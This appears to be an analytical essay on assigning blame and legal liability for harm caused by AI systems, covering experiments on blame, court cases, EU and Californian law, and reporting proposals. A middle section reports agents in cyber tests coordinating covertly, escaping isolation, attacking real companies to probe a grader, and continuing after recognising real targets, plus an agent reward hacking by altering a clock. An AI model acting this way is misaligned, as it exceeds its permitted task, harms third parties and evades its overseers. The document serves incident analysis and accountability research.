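| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 | 68.9 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 | 69.3 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the user didn't name the means, and by only another 0.3 when the user didn't set the goal either. On these figures, setting a goal added almost nothing to blame, which counts against the goal view as a description of how people judge. But the goal, making money, was innocent, while the user who named the means was asking for a crime. Ratings of foresight rose and fell with blame, as the foresight view predicts.

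Blame also depended on who set the goal. Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. The person's blame was about 94. The AI's was about 25, half of what a human user received for giving the same instruction.

Another version added the developer, which had either released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both cases, which is reasonable if a developer that skips tests should have known what they would show. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had set only an innocent goal, but barely affected the ratings of the AI.

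In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied the options open to a person. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out the unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they and others were.

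People with only one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups didn't differ significantly. People with one action also chose faster and more accurately, whereas cutting six options to four or two didn't significantly improve accuracy. Participants could always refuse but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because refusing couldn't save the drone.

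This partly fits the circumstances view, because removing a person's last real choice removed most of their feeling of responsibility. But participants didn't hold the developer any more responsible when they had less choice themselves. (Ratings of the AI did differ between the groups with one and six actions, although the abstract reports no change.) People with several buttons also felt responsible for the final crash even though nobody could have prevented it, so their feeling of responsibility depended on having apparent choices, whether or not those choices could have helped. The study measured how people judged their own role, and an outsider might judge it differently.

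Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, come closest to testing the foresight view with obligation added. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The jurors said whether each party had helped cause the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had been able to, then divided the fault between the parties by percentage. Nguyen and colleagues ranked parties that had caused harm unintentionally highest if they had both the obligation and the ability to prevent it, and lowest if they had neither.

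When the fault lay between the victim, the user and the deployer, the higher-ranked party received at least as much as the lower-ranked one in 84.0 per cent of 381 pairs, compared with 57.6 per cent if each juror's shares were shuffled at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37.3 per cent of 287 pairs, compared with 26.9 per cent by chance. Obligation and ability therefore predict who gets more blame much better than how much each party gets. The yes-or-no questions may have been too coarse, or the jurors may have cared about other things, possibly including the kind of choice each party made.

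About 36 per cent of the jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI itself, and had to reassign it when Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault. One juror, who had given the AI 15 per cent, raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 per cent and the user's from 35 to 45, but lowered the share of the deployer, which had put the system to use, from 40 to 30. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Part of this may be rescaling, since the other parties' percentages have to rise when one party drops out. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 verdicts still shifted extra blame to the user or the victim.

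*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating a task. In the 2022 experiment, participants solved logic puzzles that determined another person's pay, and could let an agent's performance count in place of their own. The agent was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. Participants could then punish or reward one another. The paper concludes that artificial agents may help people evade punishment. If so, anyone who expects a bad result has a reason to delegate the task to a machine.

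## When different organisations set the task and build the environment

Delegating work to another company, like delegating it to a machine, can make it harder to tell who is to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described *the problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had errors, but its makers had also left out hardware safeguards, tested it poorly and responded slowly to early reports of harm.

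This differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. When many people contribute to a harm, several may well deserve blame, but outsiders struggle to find out which ones and how much.

Blame may then fall on whoever was closest. In 2019 the anthropologist M. C. Elish called this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In an automated system, blaming the nearest human operator can protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. Her evidence is case histories, which show that this happens but not how often.

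The parties behind an AI agent each have different information. The developer has seen how the model behaves in training, the supplier of a training or test environment knows what its network connects to, the deployer knows whom the system will affect, and the user sees what it does in use. The user is often the human closest to the agent's actions. For example, OpenAI recommends a setting for its coding tool in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions, then either blocks a risky one or prompts the user to confirm it. A user who approves a command they can't assess is in the position of Elish's operator. Many would probably accept the blame, since people in the drone experiment felt responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

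Theorists disagree about where to start when assigning responsibility. Hilbert starts with the people who chose the training objective, but admits that how to divide responsibility when many people build one system is still an open question. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the recipient of a service, arguing that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else. A supplier can only offer a service, and the recipient decides whether to rely on it and whether to arrange a back-up, so responsibility moves "downstream" to the recipient. On this view, the company that assembles an agent is responsible for acting on the model's output, and the user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services.

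But being able to refuse a service is little help to someone who can't tell when to refuse it, and users usually know the least. Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat, yet this rule would often lead to one. The rule works better between companies that can inspect each other's work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems so that it can choose safeguards before release. In July 2026 it was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a specified weakness and must produce a working attack on it. Hilbert uses the resulting break-in as an example, but the agents were given more than the goal of a high score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were instructed to use only the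 specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

OpenAI configured the test environment and intended it to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. Agents could install software through a shared package store, which OpenAI hosted but another company, JFrog, had developed. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that its customers' agents run with.

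The agents used the package store as a shared message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, runs for its customers. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a different motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to reject answers obtained by the wrong means. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check and would have accepted the answers. If Wijk and colleagues are right, guarding the answers better would not have removed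 the motive.

Soon after the break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. The transcripts support a less charitable reading, because agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

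OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of *alignment* (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security.

Several groups inside OpenAI were also involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders investigating an alert found agents doing much the same in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the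 package store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At the time, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

The people most directly involved were the on-call staff who let the June run continue. They may deserve some blame, since the investigation had already uncovered the message board. But OpenAI resumed the tests ten days later, when it had much stronger evidence of danger, and it had also chosen to run tens of thousands of agents around a single shared service.

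### The tests at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total. All six runs involved a test environment from Irregular, a start-up that AI companies hire to evaluate their models.

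The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
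|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them | Reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated |
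| An internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says either company could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs more closely, and that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

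The two companies had not neatly divided the task from the environment. Irregular chose the fictional company whose name matched a real one, so it set part of the task. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which described Irregular's network. Burgess's principle fits this mistake well, because Anthropic in effect made the model a promise about a network that another company controlled. Anthropic also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had listed the systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic could have added that list without Irregular's help.

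Other developers had similar trouble. Willison (2026), a programmer who collected reports of such incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), all three developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment). ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but that alone does not show that a Google model was involved in an incident.

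Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular examined only the case in which a fictional domain name matched a real one. Irregular attributed the match to "human oversight", but also said that the real domain was not widely known and that someone can register a matching domain after a test is written.

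Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are three different causes: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Irregular's proposal to keep rechecking its environments would directly address only the accident of timing. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved such problems before it offered any tests.

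Irregular ran the environment and could have found the open connection, so it isn't a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But its customers chose to test models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic admits it could have checked the network too. Blaming Irregular alone would protect larger companies that also had control.

### A faulty environment or a badly trained agent

The phrase "misconfigured environment" suggests that a well-behaved agent ended up in the wrong place. A competing explanation is that training produced an agent that takes harmful shortcuts when a task is difficult, and the environment merely made them possible.

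A sealed environment contains a badly trained agent as well as a well-trained one. Investigators who test the same model in a sound environment to see whether its training was at fault therefore need to count attempted escapes as well as successful ones. In the two main cases, OpenAI's agents repeatedly worked to get past their restrictions, whereas Anthropic says that its models used an open connection and never deliberately tried to escape.

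Mythos 5 also acted against real targets in a test where the UK government's AI Security Institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than by mistake. The Record reports that the model posed online as invented people, sent phishing emails to real developers, and inserted harmful code into a real software project. The case is still weak evidence about ordinary use because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its cyber safeguards in both tests.

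OpenAI made a closer comparison after the Hugging Face attack. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, using either the sparse prompts from research or the harness and system prompt that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer set-up could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Surroundings and instructions therefore matter a great deal, but the result doesn't show that the training was sound. A model that attacks other systems under some prompts has a dangerous tendency even if it behaves well under others, and somebody may run it without the protective prompt.

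The reverse comparison puts different models in the same faulty environment. All three of Anthropic's models attacked real systems, which suggests the environment mattered. They reacted differently to signs that the targets were real, which suggests training mattered too. But the models did different exercises and saw different signs, and Anthropic says this was not a controlled comparison. Six runs out of 141,006 can't be used as a failure rate either, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 had an open connection.

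According to an unsourced summary on the jobs site Simplify, Irregular also ran similar tests on Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, without comparable breaches. If true, this would be useful evidence, though Irregular reportedly cautioned against concluding that those models are less susceptible.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. These shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to take part. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents with the research model as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the likelihood was the same for both. Wijk and colleagues say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

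The tasks provide the clearest evidence about circumstances. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Time may explain part of this difference, since agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board.

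ExploitGym, written by yet another party, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the permitted means. If so, models must have reached correct answers to at least 8 per cent of the tasks by other means. A way to report an impossible task might have helped, since GPT-5 cheated far less in the coding tests described earlier once it could stop and ask for a human.

OpenAI's review of its own training weakens the contrast between the two explanations, since faulty training environments were part of the reason the model was badly trained. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

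More people may share responsibility when different organisations set the task and build the environment. Barber and Denain found that AI companies buy many of their training environments. A supplier's broken task could therefore encourage a habit that does harm months later in a test that another company built. The supplier might never learn of the harm. The developer is better placed to notice it because it sees the model's behaviour across all its training.

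The evidence on the Hugging Face attack supports OpenAI's view that both training and security failed. Anthropic's verdict fits the beginning of its incidents better than the end. A false statement about the network explains why the models first attacked real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a target was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model took its surroundings to be, and plans more training on this.

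A better test would rebuild the faulty environment with an imitation internet, give several models the same exercise, and show each the same evidence that its target was real. Investigators could then vary the prompt and count how many agents of each kind stopped. Outsiders can't currently run this test on the model most involved at Hugging Face, because OpenAI encrypted it and restricted access after the attack. Wijk and colleagues could therefore read its transcripts but not run it.

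### Repairs and inquiries

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. It removed the shared package store from the affected research environment, restricted outside connections, and required stronger isolation for risky code. It is also building a tool to halt tests quickly, expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and changing how it trains models and handles incidents. These measures cover the environment, the agent and the organisation, which fits OpenAI's view that no single fault was enough to cause the incident.

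Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on suppliers. Irregular said it would expand manual review of what models do and publish a paper on good practice, but Woodward noted that Irregular's plan didn't include dates or specify who was responsible for the changes.

Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a common engineering practice that encourages people to report mistakes by not punishing them. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, Anthropic accepts active responsibility, the duty to prevent a repeat, and does not address culpability. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it leaves open who wronged the companies whose systems the models entered.

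The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was the main outside inquiry to report by the end of August. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models and could remove non-public information from the published text. The agreed scope covered what the agents did, why, and whether the benchmark contributed. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate, so the account of training above relies on OpenAI's own statements. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for these causes, ideally by independent researchers.

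METR was also due to review Anthropic's transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute said its own investigation had found no harm, and it committed to an independent review. In August, The Record reported that it was unclear whether the police or any regulator had opened an investigation into the Irregular cases. Irregular would not say how many incidents there had been. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

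## How courts and statutes assign liability

Someone whose rug a robot has ruined can sue before anyone settles who deserves moral blame. The court decides whether a legal rule makes the defendant liable and whether the claimant has proved what that rule requires. Some rules depend on the purpose people gave a system, and others on its design or surroundings. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between task and environment, mainly because a reward function, which sets the robot's task, legally counts as part of the robot's design.

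### Three ways to claim for a rug

If a firm installs box-pushing robots in rented flats and one of them ruins a resident's rug, the resident has three main ways to claim compensation in the United States. Most of the law that applies is state law.

She could sue the maker for a *design defect*. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. She might propose a reward that penalizes dirtying rugs, but that would have saved her rug only if the robot could detect the rug, so she would probably have to propose a sensor as well. If carpet covered her whole floor, neither would have helped, and she would need a different proposal, such as cleaner wheels. The alternative must also be worth its cost, which is easier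 to show when a maker can spread the cost over thousands of robots.

She could instead claim *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care, against the maker, the installer or anyone else who owed her a duty. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

Under this formula, an installer who should have known about the risk is careless to leave the rug bare if the chance of a crossing is above 0.08, the threshold worked out earlier for the protective sheet. A person can therefore be negligent in choosing a reward or in arranging a room. If the resident ignored a clear instruction to cover her rug, courts in many states would reduce her award. If a jury assigned her 30 per cent of the fault, the award would fall from 5 to 3.5.

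The remaining route depends on the purpose of the work, because an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. The firm pays if a porter drags a box over the rug while making its delivery, but probably not if he damages a neighbour's rug while running a private errand. The robot was also making the firm's delivery, which favours the resident. But the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A court would therefore have to extend the rule to robots or look for carelessness by the firm itself.

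In an ordinary agency relationship, one person acts for another. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent also has a developer, who limits what it can do and adds standing instructions that the user may never see. When the installer asks for a fast delivery and the maker's reward doesn't account for rugs, it isn't obvious whose purpose the robot was serving when it crossed one.

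### *K.G.M. v. Meta*: design without content

The best-known recent verdict is about an environment that companies built for a person. Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. She couldn't easily sue over the posts she saw, because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* explains that the trial focused instead on software features, including infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

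Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led Kaley to content, so any harm came from the content. In November, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected this and sent the case to a jury. It reasoned that a company can be liable for a feature that drives someone to keep viewing harmful posts, even if there would have been no claim without the posts. This resembles the bare-rug case, in which the reward and the room were both but-for causes of the same damage. The companies could still argue to the jury that content had caused the harm.

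AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* quotes jury instructions that allowed the companies to be held liable only for harm from their platforms' design or operation, and only if the design or operation was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm. In March 2026 the jurors found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. They set damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, which owns YouTube, a 70 to 30 split, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Half of the $6 million was punitive damages.

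Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding that Instagram's design features harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said it would also appeal. A higher court may therefore still overturn the verdict.

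The AEI commentary objects that Kaley's lawyers avoided Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech by treating the platforms as defective goods. The jury formally decided only negligence, because Judge Kuhl had ruled earlier that the platforms were not "products" for product liability. The objection still applies, because infinite scroll needs content to do harm, and an appeal court may doubt that the design can be separated from the content. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists other possible grounds for appeal, including that Kaley's earlier trauma made it hard to prove what caused her harm.

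Hilbert suggests testing such claims by asking whether they can be stated without referring to specific content. A complaint about infinite scroll passes, but one about particular posts on dieting doesn't. The test is harder to apply to a recommendation system's goal, such as keeping people watching, because choosing the goal is a design decision but the result is a selection of posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a selection made by a platform's algorithm is the platform's own expression, so Section 230 immunity doesn't cover it. Hilbert notes that the appeals courts are divided on this and the Supreme Court hasn't resolved it.

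### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*: a chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in it, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas or expression within it.

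That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a feed, because nobody posted the chatbot's messages and the developer's training affected how likely they were. If a developer had rewarded a chatbot for keeping teenagers talking, a lawyer could call the reward a design defect, and the company could answer that the claim was about the messages. Hilbert reports that Judge Conway declined, at an early stage of the case, to rule that the chatbot's messages counted as speech.

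Her ruling also kept Google in the case. Google hadn't put the app into use, but Garcia alleged that it had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. This kind of claim could reach a company that trained a model for someone else's product.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that it was a product. Other courts may follow Judge Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

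### *Mobley v. Workday*: a supplier as an agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and says he was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let him proceed with the claim that Workday was the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that they delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency.

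Workday was the alleged agent, with the employers as its principals, and the judge decided only that the claim could go ahead. Hilbert is therefore wrong to describe the case as one in which a company "was held liable as a principal". In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, or how much of any discrimination came from Workday's design and how much from the criteria each employer set.

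Under this reasoning, liability depends on the function that a customer delegates. A supplier whose software only stored applications would be in a different position from one whose software decided who got an interview, even if a customer installed both programs the same way. This reasoning wouldn't help the resident with the rug, however, because it relies on discrimination statutes that expressly extend an employer's duties to its agents.

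### Purpose and design in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, gives a formal role to a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Because the definition of intended purpose includes context, it covers part of the environment. Pushing boxes in an empty warehouse and in a furnished flat could be different purposes, even with the same robot and the same reward.

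A system's purpose helps determine whether it is *high-risk*, the category with the most demanding duties short of a ban. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on those duties as its provider. So does anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it. Suppose a shop licenses a general chatbot to answer customers' questions, then adds a line to the system prompt telling it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so that line could make the shop the provider. The original provider would still have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

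Deployers of high-risk systems also have some duties concerning the system's environment. They must follow the instructions for use and, where they control the input data, make sure it suits the intended purpose. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, and the Act enforces them mainly through fines paid to the state, not to the victim.

Victims can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to pass the national laws that implement it. The German government approved its bill in December 2025. Older products remain under the national rules based on the previous directive, from 1985.

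The new directive expressly makes software a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, as well as how the maker intended them to use it. A label saying "for warehouses only" might therefore not protect the robot's maker if it could foresee that firms would install the robot in flats. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect on a product of other products used alongside it.

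Hilbert points out that American product liability usually looks for a defect that existed when the product left the manufacturer. This test is poorly suited to a robot that behaved well when sold and later learned to cut across rugs. The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer generally remains liable for defects that arise later from software under its control. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to rejecting Matthias's argument as a matter of law, although it imposes liability without showing that anyone is to blame.

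A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Someone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer for the modified part. Unrolling a rug in front of the robot would hardly count as a modification, because it leaves the robot unchanged. A landlord who did so might be careless, but if the robot was defective, the resident could still claim her whole loss from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's liability to her can be reduced if she was careless herself, but not because someone else contributed to the harm.

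### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. A robot's maker, for example, couldn't avoid a claim by saying that the robot had chosen its own route.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, however. The resident must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The maker could still argue, for example, that it had no reason to expect rugs in a warehouse. AB 316 rules out the simple version of Matthias's argument, that the machine did it, but leaves room for the fuller version, that nobody could have predicted what the machine would learn. The statute's effect will depend largely on how courts treat defendants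 who offer the first argument as evidence for the second.

### Proving who chose what

All these rules require connecting a harmful act to a person or company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up their slow internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the group has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

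Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal entity that AI agents would run and humans would own. An action would legally count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to an owner. They concede that voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough. Another problem is that the certificate wouldn't show what went wrong. The owner may have given a harmless instruction to an agent that someone else had trained badly.

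The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose address this gap more directly. Besides the designs a company rejected, they would record what it chose to optimise, and the company would update them as the system's behaviour changed. For the robot, the six parts of a report might look like this:

| Part of the report | What the robot's maker might record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who built it, when it went into use and whom to contact |
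| Optimisation intent | Fast delivery, at a cost of 1 per step; dirty floors as a known failure |
| Institutional interface | Landlords and residents affected, and how they can complain |
| Implementation | No rug sensor; a penalty for dirt considered but rejected as too expensive |
| Evaluation | Tests in bare rooms only |
| System maintenance | A review after a set number of complaints, and a log of changes |

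Gilbert and colleagues call these records "design receipts". The fourth row would give the resident the reasonable alternative design she needs, and the fifth would help her show carelessness.

For that reason, a company has a motive to write vaguely, or to avoid considering safer designs that it would then have to list. Mandatory reports and outside audits would reduce the problem, and Gilbert and colleagues want the reports to form part of external oversight where safety is critical. But an auditor can't easily find an alternative that nobody wrote down. A report also records what its author believed, which may be wrong. Before its July disclosures, Anthropic would presumably have recorded that its test network was closed. If one company trains an agent and another deploys it, a single report would cover only some of the choices that mattered.

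A *presumption of defect* would reduce the need for such records. Hilbert proposes that when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the company should have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California has had a similar rule for ordinary products since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

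The objection is that a presumption of defect replaces some wrong results with others. Take 100 claims that the available evidence can't settle, and suppose that a defect caused the harm in 30 of them. If the victim has to prove the defect, all 100 claims fail and 30 results are wrong. If the company has to disprove it and can't, all 100 succeed and 70 results are wrong. The presumption produces fewer wrong results only if companies that did nothing wrong can usually prove it. A developer with full records of its training may be able to, but a small supplier may not, especially if the deployer holds the logs of what happened.

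The EU directive is more cautious. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to. In technically complex cases, it must also presume a defect, or the defect's causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would be excessively difficult to prove. This seems the better rule, because it puts the most pressure on companies that withhold evidence.

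Neither presumption settles how several companies should divide the damages. Hilbert's model is the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which requires a company to prove its own contribution if it wants to pay only for that. The robot's maker could prove its contribution in the earlier example of dirt and scratches, where the two harms add up, but not in the bare-rug case, where no separate contribution exists. Either party might then have to pay the whole amount and recover what it could from the other. This protects the victim, but a solvent company may have to pay a bankrupt one's share.

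*Pooled compensation* would pay victims from a common fund, which avoids having to divide liability among the parties. Hilbert's two American examples are a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, and a shared insurance scheme for nuclear operators. About 60 per cent of the vaccine fund's awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert wants such funds to supplement claims based on fault, not replace them.

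A fund has to define which harms it covers, which is easier for vaccines, with their limited range of known side effects, than for agents that can do almost anything on a computer. A fund can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose 100 robot makers contribute equally, and one of them could prevent damage of 5 by spending 0.4. If it doesn't, its contribution rises by only 0.05, so prevention would cost it eight times what it would save. The fund could charge careless makers more, but it would first have to find out who had been careless.
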